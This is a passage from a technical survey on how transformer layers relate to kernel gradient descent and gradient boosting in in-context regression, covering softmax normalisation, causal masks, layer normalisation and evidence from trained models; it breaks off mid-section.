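Softmax also has an advantage over the exact construction because its safe step sizes don't depend on the number of examples. In the exact construction, a step size was safe for every prompt of n examples only if it was below 2/n. With softmax, the division changes the matrix that multiplies the errors from K to D⁻¹K, whose rows add up to one and whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. Any δ between 0 and 2 therefore keeps the errors from growing, however many examples the prompt contains.

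Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, prove that without the division that normalises attention, the largest safe step size falls in proportion to 1/n for normally distributed inputs. They also trained 32-layer models, with and without normalised attention, to predict the whole distribution of the query's label. They trained on prompts with 64 to 128 examples and tested on prompts with 40 to 200. Outside the training range, the unnormalised model's errors rose sharply, while the normalised model's errors stayed stable.

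Normalisation does not make the descent faster. With the best fixed step size, the number of layers needed depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues. In the two-example prompt, normalisation changes the eigenvalues from 1.5 and 0.5 to 1 and 1/3, so the ratio is still 3.

### A single softmax layer that classifies

With only one layer, the changed limit does not matter, and the normaliser has a different effect, which Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) study on a classification task in *Softmax ≥ Linear*. For each prompt, they draw five random class vectors on the unit sphere in five dimensions and label each of 100 example inputs with the class of the nearest vector. The model, a single attention layer with one head and no MLP, sees the examples and their classes but not the class vectors.

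Starting from zero class scores, the constructed layer gives the query the scores

c_η Σ_i y_i exp(⟨x_i, x⟩/σ²) / Σ_j exp(⟨x_j, x⟩/σ²)

where y_i is a vector with a 1 in the position of the correct class and zeros elsewhere. A final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Only two numbers remain free, the kernel width σ and the scale c_η. Dragutinović and colleagues describe the layer as one step of kernel gradient descent with a context-adaptive learning rate, since the normaliser shrinks the step for a query with many examples nearby.

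They then trained such a layer without constraining its weights and compared it with the constructed step, which has only two free numbers, both chosen by grid search. Over 512 prompts, the trained layer and the constructed step gave nearly equal losses, probabilities for the correct class and entropies. Their predictions also responded similarly to small changes in the query.

Two further comparisons separate the effects of the kernel and the normaliser. A softmax layer with σ² fixed at 1, far from the best width here, gained little from its adaptive learning rate. Ordinary kernel gradient descent with a well-chosen width and one fixed learning rate was about as accurate as the full softmax layer, but its loss was higher because its probabilities were less confident. So the kernel accounts for most of the accuracy, and the normaliser mainly improves confidence.

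The formula suggests why. The attention weights add up to one, so the class scores add up to c_η, and no class can score more than that. With c_η = 5 and five classes, the highest possible probability is 0.97, whether three or thirty nearby examples have the same label. Without the normaliser, the scores grow with the number of nearby examples. A learning rate high enough to give confident answers in sparse neighbourhoods would then make the model overconfident in crowded ones, including where its predictions are wrong.

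In most runs, the trained layer fitted the description. It attended to similar examples and copied their labels, a strategy Dragutinović and colleagues call selection. In other runs, it used what they call elimination, attending to the most distant examples and ruling out their labels. Elimination solves the same task, but it isn't kernel gradient descent in the sense used so far. Its scores are highest for distant inputs, and if every input on the unit sphere has the same score with itself, a kernel can't give two different inputs a higher score than that.

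Even for selection, a single layer is weak evidence for gradient descent. A first step from zero uses the labels themselves as values, so its output is c_η times a weighted average of nearby labels. Statisticians call this average Nadaraya–Watson smoothing and derive it without any loss or gradient. The two descriptions differ only from the second layer on, where gradient descent uses the remaining errors and smoothing would average the labels again. Dragutinović and colleagues leave deeper models and MLPs to future work.

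### Recovering kernel ridge regression with softmax and MLPs

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, show how a deep softmax network can reach the correct limit after all. Instead of updating the prediction at the query, their network first computes the coefficients of the predictor. Kernel ridge regression predicts sᵀw, where the coefficients w solve

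(K + λI)w = y

Richardson iteration is a simple way to solve such a system, repeatedly adding a multiple of the residual y − (K + λI)w to the current w. When λ is zero, this is functional gradient descent in other notation, because each step adds a multiple of the prediction error on example i to the coefficient of the bump at x_i.

Softmax attention cannot compute Kw directly, but it can compute D⁻¹Kw. Yan and colleagues therefore divide the whole discrepancy by the same row sums:

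w_new = w + η D⁻¹(y − (K + λI)w)

Numerical analysts call D a preconditioner. It changes how fast each coefficient moves but not where the iteration converges, because the discrepancy is zero at the same w with or without it. In the two-example prompt with λ = 0 and η = 0.5, the coefficients tend to (2, −2). The prediction after l steps is 1 − (5/6)^l, which approaches 1 at the same rate as the softmax network above approached 1.36.

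The formula requires dividing y and λw by the row sums as well, and softmax does not output those sums. Yan and colleagues recover them with a dummy token placed before the examples. Its score with every other token is zero, so it contributes exp(0) = 1 to each normaliser. If only the dummy token has a nonzero value, attention returns

k_i = 1 / (1 + Σ_j K(x_i, x_j))

An MLP can turn the attention output k_i into k_i / (1 − k_i), the reciprocal of the row sum. For example, if the row sum is 1.5, attention returns 0.4 and the MLP computes 0.4/0.6 = 1/1.5.

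Products need MLPs too, because an attention layer with fixed weights cannot multiply two numbers stored in the same token. The construction uses the identity ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4, so the MLP only has to approximate squares. A ReLU MLP approximates them with a piecewise linear curve, and the error shrinks as the inverse square of the number of pieces. All the arithmetic in the construction reduces to approximating x/(1 − x), x² and 1/x on bounded intervals.

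The complete network has 2L + 5 blocks for L iterations:

- Three blocks prepare the inverse row sums and the scaled labels.
- Each iteration takes two blocks. Attention in one computes −D⁻¹Kw, and the MLP in the other updates the coefficients.
- Two final blocks compute the prediction. Attention returns it divided by the query's normaliser, and the MLPs multiply it back.

For bounded inputs and labels and a Gaussian kernel, Yan and colleagues prove that the final prediction differs from kernel ridge regression by at most a constant times ε, where the constant does not depend on the number of examples N. The bound holds with a number of iterations L of order log(1/ε) and an MLP width of order √(N/ε).

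These bounds assume that λ grows in proportion to N, as λ = λ₀N with λ₀ fixed. But the best λ for noisy labels is the noise variance σ², regardless of prompt length. With λ fixed, λ₀ = λ/N shrinks as examples are added, and the sufficient number of iterations grows to order N log(N/ε). Kang and colleagues obtain a similar result for their own construction, with a sufficient depth of order n log(1/ε). Neither result proves that a shallower network must fail. The constants are also large. With λ₀ = 0.1, labels between −1 and 1 and inputs no longer than the kernel width, the formulas of Yan and colleagues require more than 1,400 blocks to guarantee an error below 0.1. The theorem is much more useful for showing how size scales with accuracy and prompt length than for predicting how many layers a real model needs.

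Kang and colleagues propose a simpler repair that also makes the plain softmax network's error easier to see. Their layers subtract a fraction ησ²/d(x) of the current prediction at x before adding the normalised correction. The value in the query's slot then stops changing only when the subtraction balances the correction. Since both contain the factor 1/d(x), the normaliser d(x) cancels. For σ² = 0.1, the two-example prediction settles at exactly the kernel ridge answer, 0.83. However, the layers need direct access to the normaliser, which a standard transformer does not provide.

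The network of Yan and colleagues is closer to a standard transformer, but its tokens already contain the squared length of each input and markers for the dummy token and the query. The attention mask also changes between the preparation, the iterations and the final blocks, and every example receives values from all the others, which a causal mask would prevent.

Much of the original interpretation still applies to this network. Attention compares inputs through a kernel, and depth determines the number of steps in an iterative method that solves a regression problem on the prompt. But each step now takes two blocks, and the slots updated at each step contain coefficients instead of prediction errors. The query's label slot stays at zero until the last block, so the construction is a poor literal model of the networks Yan and colleagues trained, in which linear readouts at successive layers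 give increasingly accurate predictions at the query.

### What else an MLP could do

In Yan and colleagues' construction, the MLPs only do arithmetic. An MLP in a trained model could also change the inputs or the label slots, and the induction behind the exact construction helps determine which of these changes are harmless.

If an MLP replaces the input x with φ(x) at every position, the next attention layer uses the kernel K(φ(x), φ(x′)), which is still symmetric and positive semidefinite. The layer takes an exact gradient step on the same prompt loss, but possibly in a different function space from the layer before it. If the MLP comes before all the attention layers, they share one new kernel, and nothing else changes. Such an MLP is a natural way for a network to learn a useful notion of similarity.

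An MLP might instead add some function g(x) to every label slot. An example's slot becomes y_i − f(x_i) + g(x_i) and the query's becomes −f(x) + g(x). These are the values the construction would hold if the predictor were f − g. The MLP therefore supplies a prediction fixed by its weights, which the later layers correct using the prompt.

The match breaks when the change depends nonlinearly on what the slot already contains. The MLP applies the same formula at every position, but the slots contain errors at the examples and the negated prediction at the query. A ReLU that sets negative slots to zero, for instance, would delete the errors on examples whose predictions are too high and every positive prediction at the query. A network could avoid this by marking the query, as Yan and colleagues do.

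### A causal mask gives each position its own predictor

A causal mask can do harm even when the query comes at the end of the prompt and receives values from all the examples, because the mask changes how the slots that supply those values develop.

In the earlier two-example prompt, with exact kernel scores and no softmax, the mask stops example 1 from receiving values from example 2, while example 2 receives values from both. The two slots still shrink to zero, but the prediction tends to 0.35 instead of 1. If the examples swap places, so that the one labelled −1 comes first, the prediction tends to 0.90. Without the mask, the order of the examples makes no difference.

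Even with many layers, the network's limit is the predictor given by a single pass through the examples, which fits each one in turn and never returns to earlier ones. A predictor fitted only to example 1 places a bump of height 1 there. This bump predicts 0.5 at example 2, where the label is −1, so a bump of height −1.5 is added there to correct the error. The prediction for the query is then 0.8 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.35. At the first input, the final predictor gives 0.25, although the label is 1. The slot of example 1 still contains zero because it holds the error of a predictor built from example 1 alone.

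Sander and Peyré (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, study this kind of process under the name causal kernel descent. Their sequences follow a rule x_{t+1} = f(x_t), where f is a function from an RKHS that differs from sequence to sequence, so each token is both an input and the label of the token before it. If u_t is the current prediction of the token after x_t, one layer performs

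u_t ← u_t − η [A_tt u_t + Σ_{s<t} A_ts (u_s − x_{s+1})]

where A_ts is the kernel score K(x_t, x_s), with or without the softmax normaliser. The sum runs over earlier positions, where the next token is already known. The separate term A_tt u_t appears because position t does not know its own next token.

Sander and Peyré connect the limit to the Kaczmarz algorithm, which solves a system of linear equations by satisfying one equation at a time. Each new token projects the remaining error in the estimate of f onto the directions about which the latest input gives no information. Softmax interferes less here than in the unmasked network because the prediction's own term A_tt u_t has the same normaliser as the sum. The normaliser therefore cancels in the limit, much as it does in Kang and colleagues' fix.

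Causal kernel descent is not gradient descent in the strict sense. In a gradient step on squared errors, if the error at one example affects the prediction at another, the reverse is also true, but the mask allows influence only from earlier to later positions. For unnormalised scores with K(x, x) equal for all inputs, no other loss or inner product can restore the symmetry, because the matrix A is not diagonalisable unless all its off-diagonal entries are zero. The layers still use kernel comparisons, prediction errors and additive updates, but they no longer share one function f_l that descends a single loss.

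A long sequence can make up for the missing passes if it repeats the examples, much as ordinary gradient descent revisits them. If the two examples appear twice in the masked prompt, the prediction tends to 0.84 instead of 0.35, and with three repetitions it tends to 0.96. The cases in which Sander and Peyré prove that the prediction error vanishes are all somewhat repetitive in this way. They cover noise-free sequences of two kinds: those in which every token is a fixed rotation or reflection of the previous one, with a linear or exponential kernel, and periodic sequences with the exponential kernel. Sander and Peyré give no guarantee for general functions, though the error also fell towards zero in a simulation with a nonlinear rotation in four dimensions.

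Their transformer needs two attention heads per layer, one for the predictions u_s and one for the known next tokens. Before these layers, another layer has to copy each token into the position after it. It uses position codes whose size grows in proportion to the position, and the copying becomes exact only as the size of the codes goes to infinity. The required depth also grows with the length of the sequence. With unnormalised scores and the right step size, t layers reach the iteration's limit exactly for a sequence of t tokens. For softmax, Sander and Peyré conjecture that the number of layers has to grow faster than t.

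Training can move a six-layer softmax network away from the constructed algorithm towards something more accurate. Sander and Peyré built such a network with the constructed weights, then fine-tuned it on sequences of 100 tokens in 15 dimensions, again using rotations and reflections. After about the first 20 tokens of a sequence, the fine-tuned network predicted more accurately than the constructed algorithm with infinitely many layers. Because training started from the constructed weights, the experiment does not show whether a network would find causal kernel descent from a random start.

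## How close the match with gradient boosting is

Gradient boosting builds a predictor as a sum. Each round adds a simple predictor to correct the errors of the sum so far. Statisticians have analysed the method for more than two decades, and if a transformer layer were a round of boosting, some of their results, such as those on how many rounds to run, would carry over to transformers.

### One round beside one layer

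Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, gave the method its general form. It starts from the best constant prediction F₀ for a set of training pairs (x_i, y_i). Round m then has four steps:

1. Compute the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the current prediction F_{m−1}(x_i) at each training example.
2. Fit a simple predictor h_m, the base learner, to these numbers by least squares. It is usually a small decision tree.
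3. Find the multiple ρ_m of h_m that lowers the loss most. This is the line search.
4. Set F_m = F_{m−1} + νρ_m h_m, where the shrinkage ν is a number between 0 and 1.

For the squared loss, the numbers in step 1 are the prediction errors.

Gradient boosting needs a base learner because the gradient is defined only at the training inputs and gives no correction for a new x. Friedman replaces the gradient with the closest member of a family of functions defined for every x. In an RKHS, the kernel extends the correction to new inputs instead.

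The two ways of spreading can give quite different predictions. In the earlier prompt, the label is 1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 3. A tree with one split at 1.5 fits both errors, and with a shrinkage of 0.5 it moves the prediction to 0.5 everywhere left of the split and to −0.5 everywhere right of it. One step with the Gaussian kernel and δ = 0.5 gives 0.24 at x = 1 and almost 0 at x = 10.

| | Boosting round, squared loss | Constructed layer |
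|---|---|---|
| Starting predictor | Mean of the labels | Zero |
| Current sum | F_{m−1}, stored as a list of learners | f_l, stored as values at the prompt's inputs |
| Prediction error on example i | y_i − F_{m−1}(x_i), from the stored label | The label slot u_i |
| Base learner | A tree h_m that approximates the errors | Σ_i u_i K(x_i, ·) |
| Step size | νρ_m | δ |
| Update | F_m = F_{m−1} + νρ_m h_m | f_{l+1} = f_l + δ Σ_i u_i K(x_i, ·) |

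### Boosting a fixed smoother

The match becomes exact if the base learner is a linear smoother instead of a tree. A linear smoother, such as a moving average, turns responses y into fitted values Sy, where the matrix S depends only on the inputs.

Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Boosting with the L2-Loss*, study what happens when the same smoother is the base learner in every round. Each round leaves a fraction I − S of the errors, so after the initial fit and m further rounds the fitted values are

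F_m = (I − (I − S)^{m+1}) y

Setting the smoother S to δK gives the constructed transformer, whose errors after l layers are (I − δK)^l y. The initial fit counts as the first layer, so m further boosting steps correspond to l = m + 1 layers. Kernel gradient descent on the squared loss is therefore boosting with a fixed smoother.

With one extra round, the formula becomes (2S − S²)y. The statistician John Tukey proposed this correction in 1977 and called it twicing. It smooths the data, smooths the errors, and adds the two results. Two constructed layers do the same with the smoother δK.

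Softmax attention also fits this description. Dividing the similarities by their sums changes the smoother from δK to δD⁻¹K, which is Nadaraya–Watson smoothing when δ = 1. The stack of softmax layers in the previous section performs exact boosting with that smoother, without rescaling the kernel or reweighting the loss. Boosting with this base learner therefore converges to the same wrong limit of 1.36 in the two-example prompt. A causal mask fits less well, because a boosting round adds one function to one predictor, while the mask gives every position its own predictor.

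Some base learners gain nothing from boosting. Let S be the matrix that maps the responses to a learner's fitted values. Bühlmann and Yu show that if S is symmetric and all its eigenvalues are 0 or 1, rounds after the first don't change the fit. Ordinary least squares is such a learner, since its residuals contain nothing a linear function could fit. Adding linear attention layers keeps improving the fit only because each layer takes a partial step towards the least-squares solution.

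### The number of rounds as regularisation

When labels contain noise, the number of rounds controls how much of the noise the predictor fits. Bühlmann and Yu assume a symmetric smoother with eigenvalues above 0 and at most 1, and split the expected squared error into squared bias and variance. The bias shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The variance grows by exponentially smaller amounts each round and levels off at the noise variance σ². This slow growth partly explains why boosting often resists overfitting.

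In the two-example prompt with δ = 0.5, the smoother has eigenvalues 0.25 and 0.75. The table shows the expected squared error, averaged over the two examples, for two pairs of true values with noise of variance 1.

| Layers | True values 1 and −1 | True values 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 |

The best depth is three layers if the true values differ and one if they are equal. Boosting users can choose the number of rounds for each dataset, usually with held-out data. *Early stopping and non-parametric regression* (Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu, 2013) gives a stopping rule for kernel gradient descent that needs no held-out data. A transformer applies the same number of layers to every prompt, so its depth and step sizes have to be a compromise across prompts.

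Raskutti and colleagues also establish a close connection between early stopping and kernel ridge regression, but the two methods give different fits. After three layers, the network has fitted 58% of the pattern (1, −1) and 98% of the pattern (1, 1). Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.365 also fits 58% of (1, −1), but only 80% of (1, 1).

The step size matters as much as the number of rounds. In one of Friedman's simulations, with 5,000 noisy observations and trees with 11 leaves, boosting without shrinkage did best after 15 rounds, when its average absolute error was 0.48 times that of the best constant prediction. With a shrinkage of 0.06, it did best after 326 rounds, and the ratio fell to 0.32. A transformer with a few dozen layers could not take that many small steps.

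### Frozen weights and new errors

A boosting round fits its base learner to the current errors, whereas a transformer's weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt. This difference is not serious when the base learner is a linear smoother, because the smoother's matrix S is also the same in every round. The function that each round adds changes because the errors change, and attention recomputes that function from the label slots in every layer.

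Wei and colleagues describe boosting as choosing, from all functions of norm at most 1 in some class, the one whose values line up best with the negative gradient. When the class is an RKHS, this function has a closed form, which for the squared loss is Σ_i u_i K(x_i, ·), scaled to norm 1. Attention with kernel scores thus computes the best-fitting learner without searching over parameters.

Trees are different because their splits depend on the current errors. The tree from one round can separate two similar inputs and the tree from the next can group them, while the constructed layers use the same similarities throughout. *A functional central limit theorem for kernel gradient flow and infinitesimal gradient boosting* (Dombry and Duchamps, 2026) compares the two cases in the limit of tiny steps. For trees with a smoothed choice of splits, boosting follows a gradient flow whose kernels depend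 on the data, and its path obeys a nonlinear equation. With a fixed kernel and the squared loss, the equation is linear. The constructed transformer therefore resembles boosted smoothers much more than the boosted trees in software such as XGBoost.

Frozen weights also rule out a line search. In the two-example prompt, the sum of bumps fits the labels (1, −1) exactly when multiplied by 2, and the labels (1, 1) when multiplied by 2/3. A line search would find the right multiplier for each pair of labels and finish in one round, but a layer with a fixed δ has to use the same multiplier for both.

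Another difference is that the constructed layers take exact steps only for the squared loss, while boosting also works with other losses. Each boosting round recomputes the gradient from the labels and the current predictor, so Friedman's algorithm works for any differentiable loss and even for the absolute error, where each example contributes only the sign of its error. The update of Wei and colleagues also covers the logistic and exponential losses.

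### Joint training and intermediate layers

Boosting is greedy, meaning that each round lowers the loss as far as it can without regard to later rounds. Transformer training adjusts all layers together and usually measures only the final prediction, so an individual layer need not bring the prediction closer to the answer.

Two layers with different step sizes can fit any labels in the two-example prompt exactly. The matrix K has eigenvalues 0.5 and 1.5, so a layer with δ = 2 removes the error along (1, −1), and a layer with δ = 2/3 removes the error along (1, 1). If both labels are 1 and the layer with the larger step comes first, it changes both errors from 1 to −2, which quadruples the loss, and the next layer brings them to zero. The prediction for the query goes from 0 to 2.2 and then to 0.73, the correct kernel regression answer.

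If the smaller step comes first, the loss on the examples never rises, whatever the labels. The final prediction is the same in either order, so a training loss on the final prediction cannot favour putting the smaller step first. Both networks perform exact gradient descent in the sense that each update is a multiple of the negative gradient, but only the network with the smaller step first improves steadily, as boosting does.

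### What happens to earlier terms

Friedman calls his procedure stagewise because it never readjusts a term after adding it to the sum. A transformer's residual stream is also a sum, and no layer can delete an earlier addition. But each layer receives the sum so far as its input, so what it adds depends on all the layers before it.

This matters when a researcher removes one term. With labels 1 and −1 and δ = 0.5, three constructed layers add 0.25, 0.19 and 0.14 to the prediction, for a total of 0.58. In a finished boosted predictor, deleting the first term leaves 0.33. If the transformer's first layer is skipped, the label slots still contain the full labels when the second layer begins, so the last two layers make larger corrections of 0.25 and 0.19, and the prediction is 0.44. Measuring the first layer's contribution by removing it therefore gives 0.14, less than the 0.25 it added.

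The label slots also lose information that boosting keeps. Boosting software stores the training labels separately and computes every error from them, so a later round can correct a poor learner. In the transformer, the remaining error replaces the label in the slot. If another component of the network adds 0.1 to one example's slot, later layers fit that example as if its label were 0.1 higher.

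### Residual networks as boosting on the training set

Earlier work on boosting and deep networks fitted the blocks of a residual network to the training set, not to a prompt. The main obstacle to treating a block as a base learner is that a block outputs a vector of features, while an ordinary base learner outputs a prediction.

Huang and colleagues solve this by attaching a temporary linear classifier to the features after each block. They define the base learner as the change in the weighted classifier output from one block to the next. These changes add up to the output of the whole network because the intermediate terms cancel. Their algorithm trains one block and its classifier at a time, then gives more weight to the examples that this change classified badly. At the end it discards every classifier except the last. They prove that the training error falls exponentially with depth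 if each block improves sufficiently on the one before.

Nitanda and Suzuki (2018), in *Functional Gradient Boosting based on Residual Network Perception*, take the functional gradient with respect to the features themselves. Write the predictor as wᵀφ(x), where φ computes the features. If the objective is a function r of the features alone, a gradient step gives

φ_new(x) = φ(x) − η∇r(φ(x))

This has the form of a residual block. The actual objective also depends on the label, and its gradient is zero away from the training inputs. Nitanda and Suzuki therefore smooth the gradient so the new block also works on unseen inputs, as a base learner does in ordinary boosting.

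*Random Feature Representation Boosting* (Zozoulenko, Cass and Gonon, 2025) distinguishes boosting the predictions from boosting the features. For a linear readout W and the squared loss, the negative gradient with respect to the features is W times the prediction error. The distinction hardly matters in the constructed transformer, because the prediction has its own coordinate and the readout only reverses its sign. In a language model, it is not obvious in advance which directions of the residual stream contain a prediction.

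Zozoulenko and colleagues also show that boosting can be a practical way to train a network. Each of their blocks consists of fixed random features and a linear map that the algorithm fits to the gradient. On 91 tabular regression and classification tasks, these networks did better than residual networks whose layers were trained together. The two kinds of network differ in more than their training, but the result is still a reason not to treat layer-by-layer boosting and joint training as interchangeable.

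*Residual Networks Behave Like Boosting Algorithms* (Siu, 2019) makes the stronger claim that ordinary residual networks already boost their features, without any change to how they are trained. Siu assumes that each block, combined with the network's final classifier, is a weak learner, meaning it predicts at least slightly better than a simple baseline. This assumes much of what one would want to prove. Siu's performance guarantee also requires trainable shrinkage factors and a limit on the size of each block's output. A standard residual network has neither, so the guarantee does not cover it.

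In all of this work, the boosting rounds end with training, whereas a constructed transformer layer carries out a new round on every prompt. We therefore can't use guarantees about the training error of a boosted residual network to infer how well a transformer learns from a prompt.

### Boosting inside one attention layer

In *Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer*, published in April 2026, Saleh Sargolzaei builds boosting into the architecture. The layer first applies ordinary attention to its input x to get an estimate F. It then applies a second attention pass, with separate query, key and value matrices, to the difference x − F. A learned gate multiplies each coordinate of the result by a number between 0 and 1, and the layer adds the product to F.

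The difference x − F is the negative gradient of ½‖x − F‖² with respect to F. For this loss, the second pass has the form of a boosting round and the gate acts as shrinkage. But the loss measures how well attention reconstructs the layer's own input, which is already in the residual stream, so a perfect reconstruction would add no information from other tokens. The loss also uses no labelled examples, unlike the construction of Cheng and colleagues.

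Training adjusts the second pass together with all other weights to predict the next token, so it does not minimise the reconstruction loss either. The second pass receives the difference x − F as its input, but training does not fit its output to that difference the way gradient boosting fits a base learner. The second pass may move F closer to x or further away, whichever helps the final prediction.

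Sargolzaei trained small language models from scratch on subsets of two text collections, WikiText-103 and OpenWebText. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, so a value of 72 corresponds to an even choice among 72 tokens. The comparison includes Twicing Attention (Abdullaev and Nguyen, 2025), which applies Tukey's correction with the same attention weights A in both passes. This replaces AV with (2A − A²)V and adds no parameters.

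| Model | Parameters | WikiText-103 perplexity | OpenWebText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.4 million | 72.2 | 114.9 |
| Twicing | 7.4 million | 69.6 | 110.7 |
| Standard, wider | 8.8 million | 69.0 | 110.2 |
| Boosted | 8.7 million | 67.9 | 108.5 |

Boosted attention does best on both datasets, but widening the standard model achieves most of the same gain. On WikiText-103, the boosted model beats the standard model by 4.3 points, but it beats a wider standard model of almost equal size by only 1.1 points, or 1.6%. Twicing gains 2.6 points without adding parameters, which is better evidence that a second, corrective pass is useful in itself.

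The experiments are small. Every model has four layers and fewer than 9 million parameters, each training set contains 10 million tokens, and the results are averages over two random seeds. Sargolzaei leaves open whether the advantage would hold in larger models.

Another test took the second pass's keys and values from the original input instead of from x − F. Perplexity on WikiText-103 was 69.3, slightly worse than the wider standard model's, so the difference signal seems to matter. But using it for keys as well as values departs from the kernel construction, where the scores depend only on the inputs.

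A synthetic task gives larger gains but is harder to interpret. The model receives one of 16 stored patterns with noise added, and its output counts as correct if it is closer to the right pattern than to any other. Accuracy rises from 46.0% with one pass to 55.5% with two and 58.1% with four, matching the predictor with the smallest expected squared error. But a layer that returned the noisy input unchanged would do at least as well on average, since the pattern nearest the input is the most likely answer. The model can therefore score well by reconstructing the input, which a transformer's residual stream already preserves.

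### Where the layer normalisation goes

Gradient boosting adds each new term to a sum without changing the earlier terms. Layer normalisation can interfere with this because it subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. The original transformer of Vaswani and colleagues normalises after each addition (Post-LN), which also rescales the earlier terms. Many later models normalise only the copy of the residual stream that enters each block (Pre-LN), so the stream itself remains a plain sum.

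In the two-example prompt with inputs (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866), the label slots contain errors of 0.75 and −0.75 after the first constructed layer. Normalising each whole token, with its input and label slot together, changes them to 0.39 and −1.38. The errors were equal in size, but the second is now more than three times as large as the first, because each normalised value also depends on the token's other coordinates.

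Under Post-LN, the distorted values replace the errors in the stream. Under Pre-LN, the stream keeps 0.75 and −0.75, but the next layer still computes its update from the distorted copies. Pre-LN thus preserves the additive form without making the gradient step exact.

Sargolzaei repeated the WikiText-103 experiment with Post-LN. This time, boosted attention raised perplexity from 77.2 to 84.6. The wider standard model lowered it to 71.8, so extra parameters are not harmful in general under Post-LN.

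Sargolzaei's explanation is that normalisation mixes and rescales the coordinates, which undoes the gate's control over each one. This is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out other causes. The boosted layer adds its correction to F before normalisation, so the sum inside the layer is intact under both arrangements, and the two-pass layer might just be harder to train with Post-LN. The test also used only one random seed, although the effect is large.

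### What the gain says about ordinary layers

Cheng and colleagues proved that there are weights with which each transformer layer implements a step of functional gradient descent, if its attention scores equal a kernel. Sargolzaei writes instead that they proved each layer does implement such a step, and so presents the work as a finer-grained version of something transformers already do across layers. Sargolzaei also describes the theorem elsewhere as a result about Pre-LN transformers, but the model in the proof has no normalisation.

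The perplexity results don't show whether ordinary layers already correct one another's errors. A second attention pass might lower perplexity by adding error correction that ordinary layers lack, or by adding more rounds of the correction they already do, as extra layers would. It might also help for reasons unrelated to error correction.

The comparison model is wider but has the same four layers, so it would have been informative to test a deeper standard model of the same size too. If extra depth gave the same gain, the second pass might be acting as little more than another layer. Even then, finding out whether ordinary layers perform boosting would require measuring which prediction the standard model's layers share, what errors remain after each layer, and whether the next layer's update follows from those errors.

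## What transformers trained on regression tasks learn

The constructions so far show what a transformer can compute. To find out what it learns, researchers train transformers on random regression prompts and compare the trained models with known algorithms. The models match gradient descent most closely when they have a single layer of linear attention, and researchers can check this directly in the weights. In larger models, they mostly have to infer the algorithm from the predictions at each layer.

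### A single trained layer

Von Oswald and colleagues trained one layer of linear attention on prompts of ten examples, each with ten input coordinates. The labels followed a random linear rule without noise. They compared the layer with a linear model that took one gradient step from zero weights, using the learning rate that worked best across 10,000 tasks. The trained layer reached the same loss, and on 10,000 new tasks it produced almost the same linear models.

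Different weights can give similar predictions, so three more tests checked the match. After a correction for scale, the trained weights agreed with the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss. On inputs from a wider range than in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse together, because a learning rate tuned for small inputs overshoots on large ones. When the trained layer was applied many times in a row, with each update damped by a factor of 0.75, the loss fell exactly as it does under gradient descent, although training had used the layer only once.

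For this simple case, Zhang and colleagues proved in 2023 that training a single linear attention layer by gradient descent converges to a global minimum that closely resembles the construction.

The evidence is thinner when inputs and labels arrive as separate tokens, as they do in a language model. In this setting, a two-layer network matched only one gradient step and took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before its loss dropped, the first layer's output at each input became sensitive to the label next to it. Von Oswald and colleagues take this as a sign that the first layer copies each label into its input's token and the second performs the gradient step. They could train the network only when the first layer used softmax.

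### Symmetry and stationary points

Cheng and colleagues analyse the training loss for transformers with several layers and nonlinear attention scores. Their Theorem 1 lets each layer change only the label slots, by a step size r_l, but leaves the query and key matrices B_l and C_l free. The theorem describes a stationary point, where the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is zero, at which every B_l and C_l is a multiple of the identity matrix. If the scores form a kernel, the network at this point performs functional gradient descent. For inputs with covariance Σ, the matrices are instead multiples of Σ^(−1/2), which undoes any stretching of the inputs before the layer computes the scores.

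The main assumption is that, apart from the stretching, rotating all the inputs in a prompt together changes neither their distribution nor the covariances of their labels. This symmetry holds for normally distributed inputs with labels from either a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on dot products or a random two-layer ReLU network. The attention scores may depend on queries and keys only through their dot products, a condition that softmax and ReLU attention satisfy.

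A two-dimensional case shows how the proof works. Let B be the identity, and add εR, where ε is a small positive number and R = [[1, 0], [0, −1]]. This slightly stretches the first coordinate and shrinks the second. Rotating R by 90 degrees turns it into −R. Since rotated prompts are as likely as the originals, adding εR and adding −εR must change the loss by the same amount. But to first order these changes are opposite, so both must be zero to first order. Similarly, in any dimension, only the part of a change that is a multiple of the identity has a first-order effect. If gradient descent starts with multiples of the identity, it therefore only rescales them. The loss keeps falling along this path but cannot go below zero, so the gradient cannot stay large forever.

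This result does not guarantee that training arrives at the construction. Training starts from random matrices, and the symmetry argument does not establish whether weights near the identity move towards it or away from it. For example, the function (s − 1)² − t² + t⁴ is symmetric in t and has a stationary point at s = 1, t = 0, but gradient descent that starts with even a tiny nonzero t converges to t ≈ 0.71 or t ≈ −0.71.

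The family of weights in the theorem also contains useless stationary points. The zero matrix is a multiple of the identity, so the family includes networks whose query and key matrices are all zero. With linear attention, such a network predicts zero for every query, and the gradient of the loss is also zero. With softmax, zero matrices give every example the same weight, and the best such network predicts a multiple of the average label. The formal version of the theorem guarantees only that the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero within the family. It may never reach zero, just as the slope of e^(−t) approaches zero as t grows but never reaches it. Cheng and colleagues leave global optimality and convergence as open problems.

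### Trained matrices close to the identity

To address what the theorem leaves open, Cheng and colleagues trained three-layer networks from random starting weights on prompts with 30 examples and five input coordinates. The inputs came from a stretched sphere, with variances along its axes in the ratio 0.25 to 1 to 2.25. After undoing the stretching, they measured how far the product B_lᵀC_l was from the nearest multiple of the identity, as a fraction of the product's size.

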